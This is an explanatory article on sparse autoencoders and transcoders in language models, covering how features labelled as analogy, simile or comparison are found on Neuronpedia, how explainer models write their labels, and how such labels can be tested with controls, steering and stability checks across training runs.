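# Analogy and comparison features in sparse autoencoders of language models: how they are found, labelled and tested

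## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what would count as an analogy feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. At every word, this activity is a long list of numbers, which the SAE rewrites as a handful of active features out of many thousands. A feature's activation measures how strongly the feature is present at a given point in a text. Most features also have a label, a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "legal terms". Researchers commonly get a label by collecting passages on which the feature is active and asking an ordinary language model what they share (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*).

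Some of these labels are "analogies" or "similes and comparisons". They don't establish that the model has a part for analogy, because both words in "analogy feature" are vague. Features come from a training procedure that makes no reference to meaning, and "analogy" covers anything from 3:6::2:4 to Romeo's remark that Juliet is the sun.

### Tokens, layers and single neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier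 layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

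A single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP, often has no one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything, because one could rotate all the coordinates, adjust the surrounding matrices to match and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

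The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra features in directions that were no longer perpendicular, which caused some interference. Storing the extra features was still worthwhile because features that are rarely present rarely interfere with each other.

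### The autoencoder, with a case small enough to check by hand

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Let x be the model's vector at one token, and let f be a much longer list with one activation per feature. The encoder computes f from x, and the decoder rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row i of W_enc is the direction that switches feature i on, and column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i adds to the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make this quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

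L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activation, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The formula assumes that each decoder column has length one. Without some such constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

For a toy case, take a residual stream with two dimensions and a model that keeps track of three properties of a text: that it is legal, that it is in French, and that it likens one thing to another. Give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

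- legal: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- comparison: (−0.5, −0.87)

A legal text of strength 2 then produces the vector (2, 0), while the other two properties at the same strength produce (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). Neither coordinate corresponds to a single property, and neurons are hard to interpret for the same reason.

An SAE could have three features with exactly these directions in both encoder and decoder, and no offsets. For the vector (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns that into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). Activations of 3, 1 and 1 also give (2, 0), because the three directions cancel when added together, and so do infinitely many other combinations. The penalty selects the correct combination, since it is 2λ for that one and 5λ for 3, 1 and 1. Bricken and colleagues make the general point that nobody can recover a long list from a shorter vector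 without knowing that most of the list is zero.

The toy example breaks down when a text has several properties at once. If a text is both legal and French, each at strength 2, the encoder returns 1, 1 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. If all three properties are equally present, the vector is (0, 0) and no feature activates. The sparsity penalty also lowers activations slightly when only one property is present. With λ at 0.4, the best activation for (2, 0) is 1.8, the value that minimizes (2 − f)² + 0.4f. Two common variants control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which an activation counts as zero.

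The loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats good reconstruction and the recovery of real structure as separate achievements. The real structure is known in advance in the toy example, but not in a language model.

### What one can read off a feature

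Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Activation density is the share of tokens in a text sample on which a feature is active. If fewer than 300 of a million features are active on an average token, the average density is below 0.03%. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE had a density of zero in a sample of ten million tokens. Density is a quick first check on a label. For example, a feature labelled "analogies" that is active on one token in ten must respond to much more than analogies.

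Density and example passages describe what activates a feature. To describe what a feature does to the model's output, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take its decoder direction, apply the model's final normalisation and multiply by the unembedding. This gives every vocabulary token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the feature's promoted tokens. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, promotes "association", "synonymous", "connotations" and several Spanish and French words related to "associate". Liu and Deng also found some causal support for this reading by removing features from a running model. Removing a feature with coherent promoted tokens changed the top token's score more than removing a matched control feature did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

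Promoted tokens are much less informative in early layers than in the final layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer features promote a coherent set of tokens, while more than half of final-layer features do. The model's early features mostly detect input tokens, so a jumbled list of promoted tokens in an early layer is no evidence against a label.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a model at one place. A transcoder describes a step of its computation. It has the same encoder and decoder, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

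L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ f_i

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Transcoders also provide a way to connect features across layers. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the given text, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product is the same for every text, so researchers can examine what a supposed comparison feature feeds into in general, without collecting examples.

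Recent work has weakened the contrast with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, and that neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations. The mixture of things a neuron responds to appears when samples come from its whole range of activations. Transcoder features are still clearly better at picking out narrow items. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and looked at the passage that activated each most strongly. The feature was active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neuron for close to none. "Is to" and "just as" are two-word phrases, so transcoders may well have features for the phrasing of comparisons, whether or not they have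 any for comparison itself.

### Similes, metaphors and analogies

A simile compares two things explicitly, usually with "like" or "as", while a metaphor describes one thing as if it were the other. Both terms describe the wording, not what the two things are supposed to have in common. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) is the classic account of what they have in common.

The psychologist Gentner divides what people know about a subject into attributes, which apply to one object (the sun is yellow), and relations, which join two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). A comparison transfers knowledge from a familiar domain, the base, to another, the target. In an analogy, the relations are transferred but the attributes are not. Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like our solar system infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

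Some relations also fail to carry over. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, yet only "more massive than" carries over to the atom. Gentner explains that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass is connected to attraction and orbit, but heat is not.

Counting shared attributes and shared relations also sorts the other kinds of comparison, with examples from Gentner:

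| Kind | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | The X12 star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | few | many | The hydrogen atom is like our solar system |
| Abstraction | few | many | The hydrogen atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | few | few | Coffee is like the solar system |

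Four of the five sentences contain "like", and each of the four is a different kind. Metaphors make comparisons without the word. Gentner reads "Juliet is the sun" as mostly relational, since Juliet appears above Romeo and brings him hope. "She's a giraffe" conveys one attribute, height.

Analogy has no sharp boundaries. Gentner treats literal similarity and analogy as two ends of a continuum, and Gentner and Markman, in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argue that people use the same process of alignment for both. A feature active on both would be reasonably coherent, though "comparisons" would be a better label for it than "analogies". The phrase "rising and falling GNP" is further from a clear analogy. Gentner and Clement count it as part of a whole system of extended meanings, and a tester has to decide before looking at the activations whether a comparison feature should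 respond to it.

A four-term analogy, A is to B as C is to D, makes the relation easy to see. In 3:6::2:4, only the relation matters: the second number is twice the first. 3:6::200:400 is therefore just as good an analogy, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Some four-term analogies, however, rest on a relation that has no name. Given "horse is to donkey as wolf is to", people choose "fox". Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, cites an early model of such answers in which "fox" is chosen because it has the same position relative to "wolf" as "donkey" has relative to "horse".

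### Four claims in one phrase

An "analogy feature" may be one that responds to the words people use to compare things, responds to comparison itself, represents one particular relation, or helps the model transfer a relation from one pair to another. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Cue words are words and phrases that often signal a comparison, such as "like", "as" or "is to". A comparison-word feature responds to particular cue words, or to vocabulary such as "analogy" and "similar". The typical evidence for one is that it is active on "like" in both "I like tea" and "he fought like a lion", and inactive when a writer makes the same comparison without the word. A feature that is active only on the "like" of similes is harder to classify, because it would be inactive on "I like tea" but would still depend on a word. SAEs do make distinctions that fine. Cunningham, Ewart and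 colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a feature for apostrophes that was inactive on some of them, and other features for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

A comparison feature is active when a passage likens one thing to another, whatever the wording. To support the claim that a feature is of this kind, a tester needs to show that it is active on comparisons with no cue word, such as "Juliet is the sun", and inactive on cue words with no comparison, as in "as of Monday". Lamsiyah and colleagues state the general principle that a control must hold constant whatever the claim treats as essential. They rank a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask for hard negatives and counterexamples. Selected examples are especially poor evidence here because passages that make a comparison so often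 contain a cue word that a comparison feature and a cue-word feature can have the same top passages.

Templeton and colleagues could check fairly well whether the labelled concept was present when a feature was active. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature became active when the concept was present, and a claim that a feature detects comparison "whatever the wording" depends on that reliability. A miss is also ambiguous, because an SAE can split one concept over several features, or a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one. If a feature is inactive on "Juliet is the sun", that counts against its label but doesn't show that the model did not represent the comparison.

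A relation feature represents one relation, such as opposite-of or capital-of. A capital-of feature should be active on Paris with France and on Tokyo with Japan, but not on Paris with the Seine. Even a flawless comparison feature is not evidence of a relation feature. It is equally active when a text compares the atom to the solar system and when it compares a terrier to a rat, so its activation does not distinguish between relations. A relation feature is not evidence of a comparison feature either, because "Paris is the capital of France" contains the capital-of relation but makes no comparison.

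Relation transfer is taking the relation that holds in one pair and applying it to a new item, as in completing "Paris is to France as Berlin is to". A capital-of feature might be active throughout that prompt and contribute nothing to the answer. A correct answer is weak evidence of relation transfer, since "Germany" is a likely word after "Berlin" in any case. The same difficulty has been central to the long dispute over whether language models reason by analogy. In the 2025 article, Gentner describes a study in which GPT-3 did well on a battery of analogy problems, and a later one in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems absent from their training data. Those models are long out of date, but newer models could also be giving remembered answers.

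Evidence for relation transfer therefore has to come from steering, which means raising or suppressing the feature while the model runs. Suppressing capital-of should make "Germany" less likely in the analogy without affecting unrelated uses of the word. Replacing it with a feature for the language of a place should push the answer towards "German", which would be stronger evidence. Transcoders can suggest which features to steer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can add to the output of every later MLP, to chart how features lead to an answer. The charts take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. This is a problem for studying analogies, which depend on relating "Berlin" to the right earlier words. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn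 Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that in a toy model such transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. A model that first finds the relation and then applies it is using such a chain, so a transcoder could misrepresent it in the same way.

Successful steering would not fully prove that the model normally uses the feature, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit changed a model's answer by connecting two components. One tracked the concept but had no link to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore worked through a route the model had not been using. Steering tests can also miss a feature that the model does use, because suppressing it may change nothing if the model has a second route to the answer.

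## Searching published feature collections for analogy and comparison

Researchers can look for analogy and comparison features without training an SAE. Neuronpedia, a public website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, hosts more than 50 million features and other directions from models ranging from OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) to Google's Gemma-4-31B. Each feature has its own page.

Users can search for features by label or by text. A label search takes a word such as "analogy" and returns the features whose labels are closest to it in meaning. A text search runs a passage through the model and returns the features most active on it. Neuronpedia lets the user narrow these results to particular words or layers. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a version of text search that covers one SAE at a time, lists the top features for each token and hides features above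 a chosen density.

Text search is the more promising method for finding comparison features because it doesn't depend on labels. A researcher could enter "Juliet is the sun" and "Juliet is the daughter of Capulet" and look for features that are active only on the first. Lin demonstrated a similar search for a feature that responds to words starting with z. He raised the density limit, since such a general feature should be active more often than a feature for "zebra". He then tested a candidate on 427 z-words from Scrabble, and it was active on all of them. There is no complete list of comparisons, so researchers would have to test a comparison feature on a varied sample.

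### Reading a feature page

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a feature's address consists of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. For example, gemma-2-9b-it@20-gemmascope-res-131k:39505 is feature 39505 of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. "Gemmascope" is Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, "res" stands for the residual stream, and "131k" is the SAE's width, or number of features.

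The label is at the top of the page, usually with the name of the explainer, the language model that wrote it. The promoted tokens are listed under "positive logits", and the tokens whose scores the feature lowers most are under "negative logits". The page also gives the activation density. Neuronpedia sampled 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each for feature 39505, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature's density of 0.080% means it activated on about 2,500 of them.

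The scores beside the promoted tokens are hard to compare between models. The highest is 0.12 on one Gemma 4 page where all ten tokens express similarity, and 0.17 on a Llama page where only one of the ten makes sense. A pattern among the tokens is more informative than the size of their scores.

A full page also shows the passages on which the feature is most active and a box for testing new text. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the box is there because the top examples can be misleading. Saved copies of the pages often show the notice "No Known Activations" instead of the passages, even when the density implies thousands of active tokens. Anyone working from such a copy has to judge the label by the promoted tokens and the density.

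### Three pages read closely

Neuronpedia labels feature 11772 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small "comparisons or similes". The tokens it promotes include "lihood", "liness" and "ened", which can be the endings of "likelihood", "likeliness" and "likened". "Likened" expresses comparison but "likelihood" does not, so the words have only the stem "like" in common. A second label on the same page, "variations of the word 'like'", fits better.

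Feature 11772 has a density of 0.004%, which means it is active on about one token in 25,000. Two features for "like" in layer 6 of the same model are active roughly 20 and 40 times as often, so feature 11772 probably covers only a small part of the word's uses. The page could support calling it a rather narrow comparison-word feature, but it gives no reason to expect the feature to activate on similes that use "as".

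Neuronpedia labels feature 160 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small "comparisons using 'like a...' phrases". The feature's promoted tokens include "sponge", "snail", "miniature" and "predator", which could plausibly continue a simile, as in "soaks up facts like a sponge" or "moves like a snail". However, they also include "bunch" and "lot", which fit phrases such as "it looks like a lot of work" that are hardly similes.

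This page also best supports the claim about words, though here the cue would be a phrase. A comparison feature is still possible, since the model has to predict a comparison before "snail" becomes a good guess. Three sentences would help distinguish the two explanations. "He climbed the stairs like a snail" has both the phrase and the comparison, "I would like a snail" has only the phrase, and "on the stairs he was a snail" has only the comparison. A feature active on the first two depends on the phrase, while one active on the first and last fits its label much better.

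Feature 39505, in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, promotes "analogy", "metaphor", "likened" and "metaphorical", along with some unrelated tokens such as "UnityEngine". One of its labels is "analogy and comparison". The promoted words are mostly ones people use to talk about comparisons, and writers use such words much less often than they make comparisons. The feature could therefore be active only when a text discusses analogies, as in "the analogy breaks down here", or it could be active on any comparison and make the model more likely to name it as one.

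The page could therefore support either the claim about words or the claim about comparison. A tester could distinguish between them using "the word 'analogy' comes from Greek", which mentions analogy without making one, and "Juliet is the sun", which makes an analogy without mentioning the word. None of the three pages supports the claims about relation features or relation transfer, because none identifies a particular relation or includes steering results.

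### What a label search returns

The wider results can be read the same way. The table shows a selection from four model families, with widths either rounded to the nearest thousand or written as they appear in the collection's own names.

| Model | Layer | Feature | Width | Density | Label (some shortened) | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | feature 9180 | 25k | 0.040% | phrases that indicate similarity or comparison | akin, reminiscent, rife, devoid |
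| GPT-2 small | 6 | feature 4442 | 25k | 0.036% | references to metaphors and analogies | metaphor, analogy, drowning |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | feature 11051 | 25k | 0.024% | comparisons or likenings | isons, favorably, twins |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | feature 24110 | 25k | 0.084% | comparisons or analogies using the word "like" | lihood, lier, ours |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | feature 12288 | 25k | 0.164% | comparisons using the word "like" | wont, wherein, except |
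| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | feature 2393 | 16k | 0.192% | comparisons or analogies | parametrize, like, such |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | feature 2425 | 16k | 0.432% | phrases indicating comparison or similarity | like, seperti, kuten, zoals |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | feature 31478 | 32k | 0.042% | similes using the words "like" or "as" | like, a, fast |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | feature 10531 | 16k | 0.224% | various forms of metaphors and analogies | metaphor, symbolically, symbolism |
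| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | feature 10312 | 16k | 0.181% | metaphors and analogies in the text | metaphor, figurative, allegory |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | feature 23355 | 32k | 0.148% | comparison or simile | follows, cribed, paragus |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | feature 4339 | 32k | 0.228% | analogies that highlight connections | analogy, apter, owitz |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | feature 120051 | 131k | 0.008% | similes and comparisons starting with "like" or "as" | eldo, yourself, sustain |
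| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | feature 118197 | 131k | 0.055% | similarity and comparison | similar, comparable, analogous |

Many of these labels mention comparison, but the promoted tokens suggest a feature for a particular word. The clearest example is the feature in layer 10 of Llama, whose promoted tokens form "as follows", "ascribed" and "asparagus" when "as" is put in front of them. The label may have come about because "as" appears in similes, but a completion like "asparagus" does not suggest a simile feature. Feature 11051 of GPT-2 small promotes "isons" and "favorably", which would follow "compar-" and "compares".

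The layer 0 feature cannot be a comparison feature, because its SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer has run. Attention has not yet brought in anything from other words, so the feature can depend only on the current token and its position. Its promoted tokens also raise doubts about the label "similarity". "Akin" and "reminiscent" fit, but "rife", "devoid" and "conducive" do not. All five are adjectives that normally take a preposition, as in "akin to", "rife with" and "devoid of".

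Promoted tokens are harder to use in early layers, as Liu and Deng found for Llama. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, "like" and "such" appear among fragments of program code and unrelated words in other scripts. But in layer 4, Neuronpedia has a feature whose promoted tokens are all forms of "similar" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and German.

The Gemma 4 feature is the best candidate for a comparison feature in the table. Its label includes the explainer's reasoning, which quotes some of the passages with the strongest activation. One describes Governors Island "as a pair of conjoined pancakes". Of the ten most active tokens, only "similar" and "as" are cue words. The others include "yet", "this" and "it", so the feature does not seem to track a single word. However, one of the quoted passages calls something "structurally distinct", which asserts a difference. The feature may respond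 whenever a text compares two things, whether or not it says they are alike.

### What the search gets wrong

A label search for "comparison" also returns features for grammatical comparison. Neuronpedia has a feature labelled "comparative words or phrases" that promotes "than". Another feature for "than" promotes "tripled", "doubled" and "twice", so it seems to concern quantities. Neuronpedia's "comparisons or contrasts" feature promotes "sexes", "sides" and "halves", which all follow naturally after "both". A feature labelled "superlatives or comparisons" promotes "importantly", "mornings" and "Americans", which suggests that it concerns the word "most".

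A feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, can help identify a bad search match when its promoted tokens are uninformative. Neuronpedia lists a Gemma 2 feature for "comparison and contrast" whose promoted tokens are all noise. The feature is active on 1.811% of tokens, or about one in 55. That is far too often for a feature that picks out passages comparing two things, unless it stays active throughout each passage.

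Missing results are harder to notice. In the SAE that contains the Gemma 4 candidate, feature 131024 has no label, and feature 131025 is labelled "highlighted in yellow", which seems to describe the explainer's input rather than the feature. If either responded to metaphors, a search for "metaphor" would not find it. A text search could, but Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, the release page for this collection, lists that search as not enabled. A label search that finds nothing therefore can't show that an SAE lacks a comparison feature.

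### Whether another training run would find the same feature

Every page describes a feature from one SAE training run, which began with random weights. If a second run on the same data produced no such feature, it would be odd to call the first one a part of the language model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured how often this happens across 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

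They took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as found if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. That is an angle of about 45 degrees, which sounds lenient, but two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The reappearance rate of feature i is then

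p_i = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The paper tabulates this setting twice, with 45% and 52% of features stable and 8% and 10% unstable. Longer training did not remove the unstable group, which still made up about 8% of features after ten billion tokens.

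The share of unstable features varies with the layer and the kind of SAE. In GPT-2, 22% of features were unstable in layer 4 and 3% in layer 10. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.5% were unstable at the same width. SAEs with the plain ReLU and sparsity penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs, with 0.3% unstable and 81% stable features at similar sparsity, but they reconstructed the model's activity less well. JumpReLU SAEs were in between. This is fairly encouraging for the features in the table, because the GPT-2 ones come from plain ReLU SAEs and several of the Gemma 2 and Llama ones come from JumpReLU SAEs. However, Gerasimov and colleagues did not test those particular SAEs, so their results give only a base rate.

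Stable and unstable features also differ in their labels. Among features whose labels predicted activation reasonably well, the word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of stable features' labels and 4.1% of unstable features' labels. "Substring" appeared in 11.3% of stable features' labels and 38.9% of unstable features' labels. Typical examples are "the phrase 'so as to'" for a stable feature and "the substring 'Tor'" for an unstable one. GPT-5 classified labels as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy in a test with equal numbers of each.

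By this measure, a feature for "like a..." phrases seems likely to reappear, and a feature for words beginning with "as-" seems more doubtful. But the percentages are easy to misread because there were far more stable labels (6,547) than unstable ones (1,020). For "phrase", this works out to about 2,100 stable labels and 42 unstable ones, so a label with that word almost always belonged to a stable feature. For "substring", it works out to about 740 stable labels and 400 unstable ones, so nearly two in three still belonged to stable features.

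A convincing label doesn't show that a feature will reappear in other SAE training runs, so this has to be checked separately. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of those features were stable across runs, but their labels could still score highly.

A feature that doesn't reappear in another SAE may still reflect something in the model. As a group, the unstable features of one SAE occupied much the same region of the model's activity as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial case with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. A language model could represent likeness in such a region, and one SAE might then have a single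 "similes" feature where another has several that are hard to name. The region would exist in the model regardless, but whether an SAE had a "similes" feature for it would depend partly on chance in training.

### How the width of the SAE changes what there is to find

A wider SAE can replace one feature with several narrower ones, even with the same seed. This is called feature splitting. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features. A weekday feature in the narrowest SAE became separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the SAE with 49,152 features.

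Larger SAEs learn new features as well as splitting existing ones. Using the same cosine threshold of 0.7, Bussmann and Leask found that about 65% of a larger SAE's features resembled something in the smaller one, as copies or splits, while the other 35% were new. They checked the distinction by adding features from the 1,536-wide SAE to the 768-wide one, one at a time. Reconstruction error fell for 628 of the 657 new features but rose for 598 of the 879 similar ones, because the smaller SAE already represented what they added.

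Neuronpedia has SAEs of several widths for the same layer, and a label search finds a comparison feature at most of them:

| Width | Feature | Density | Label (some shortened) | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | feature 297 | 2.327% | similes using the word "like" | lihood, wildfire, clock |
| 1,536 | feature 1164 | 2.291% | similes or comparisons | spaghetti, sponge, Frankenstein |
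| 3,072 | feature 1484 | 0.511% | comparative phrases expressing resemblance | lier, crap, something |
| 12,288 | feature 10743 | 0.108% | comparisons or similes | lihood, wildfire, clock |
| 24,576 | feature 598 | 0.076% | comparisons and analogies using the word "like" | lier, heaven, slap |
| 49,152 | feature 25595 | 0.084% | phrases that indicate comparisons or analogies | pired, depicted, well |
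| 49,152 | feature 43331 | 0.010% | the term "similarly" | situated, sized, shaped |

The simile feature's density falls by a factor of 30 between widths 768 and 24,576, but most of that fall would happen even if the feature did not split into specialised ones. In the SAEs of Bussmann and Leask, between 35 and 44 features were active on an average token at every width, so the average density fell from about 4.6% at width 768 to 0.17% at width 24,576. If Neuronpedia's SAEs are similar, the simile feature had about half the average density at both widths. The widest SAE does have separate features for what appear to be "as" (as in "aspired" and "as depicted") and "similarly", which would be consistent with splitting.

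The rows also match only by label, so "as" and "similarly" may never have belonged to the feature for "like". Bussmann and Leask had better evidence for their weekday feature, because its direction was close to the mean of the directions for the individual days. The same check would work here. If the feature at width 768 is a general comparison feature, its decoder direction should be close to the mean of the directions for "like", "as" and "similarly" at width 49,152. If it is close only to the direction for "like", it was already a comparison-word feature at width 768.

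## How a language model writes a feature's label

Neuronpedia labels one feature at width 768 "similes using the word 'like'" and another at width 1,536 "similes or comparisons". The features may differ less than their labels do, because an explainer model wrote each label separately from a small sample of evidence. A label's wording depends on which passages the prompt includes, how it presents them and which explainer model is used.

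### The original procedure

The usual method of labelling features was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as lists, with one token and its activation on each line. "Moves like a snail" might become "moves 0", "like 8", "a 5" and "snail 1". GPT-4 replied with a short description, which became the neuron's label.

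GPT-4's prompt showed which tokens in the five excerpts left the neuron inactive, but it included no excerpts in which the neuron was inactive throughout. GPT-4 was therefore unlikely to distinguish a neuron that responds to similes from one that responds to the word "like".

Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Dan Mossing with finding "simile neurons" by comparing neurons with token baselines. A token baseline predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone, so a neuron whose activation differs from the prediction must also depend on context. This comparison is better evidence than a label because it rules out a neuron that responds equally to every "like", though the remaining neurons could still respond only to "like" in similes and ignore metaphors such as "Juliet is the sun".

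OpenAI acknowledged that the method describes what activates a neuron but not the neuron's effect on later processing. Its example was a neuron active on full stops, which could help predict a capital letter or count sentences. A neuron active on "like" could likewise mark a comparison or just help predict a noun. Most of OpenAI's labels also scored poorly. A separate audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident of them.

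Researchers now mostly label SAE features instead of neurons, use cheaper explainers and show them more passages in a more readable form. Lee and colleagues printed each excerpt as ordinary text followed by a list of its most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When GPT-3.5 was the explainer, five of the researchers rated the labels blind, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, it was about 4.4 for both formats. The older format seems to have been a problem mainly for weaker explainers.

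### Which passages the explainer reads

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe the open-source pipeline they built, which produced many of Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 and Llama. They collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the activations after each passage. They told the explainer, Llama-3.1-70B, to end its reply with one short interpretation. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

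The choice of text affects which features can be labelled. In one wide SAE for Gemma-2-9B, 15% of features were never active in the web sample, compared with 1% in a sample closer to the SAE's training data. A feature for poetic metaphor could easily be missed if the sample contained little poetry. Short passages can also cut off long comparisons: if a writer describes the solar system for a paragraph before turning to the atom, a window of 32 tokens would show only one half of the analogy. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long contexts, and left them for later work.

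A feature's label can depend on whether the explainer is given passages from only the top of the feature's activation range or from the whole range. In one comparison, the top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The wider label predicted the feature's activation much better, so the feature responded partly to the letters "buff". A feature for "like" could be mislabelled in the same way. If it is most active on similes and weakly active on "likewise" and "I like tea", an explainer given only the top passages will probably label it a simile feature.

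Sampling the whole range can also hide a real pattern. Another feature's top passages were about food, often leftovers, and the explainer identified this pattern from them. Given passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which predicted activation little better than chance. A comparison feature would be especially vulnerable to this problem. Its weaker activations could fall on "as", "a", "of" and other words around a comparison, and the explainer might detect only function words.

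Asking the explainer to reason before answering did not help much. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, found in an earlier version that explainers given extra information tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. The worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt shows how a detail can end up in a label. It presents "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the answer as common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment. All three passages are cheerful, but three passages can't establish that the feature depends on positive sentiment. Similarly, if a comparison feature's top passages all came from novels, its label could include "literary".

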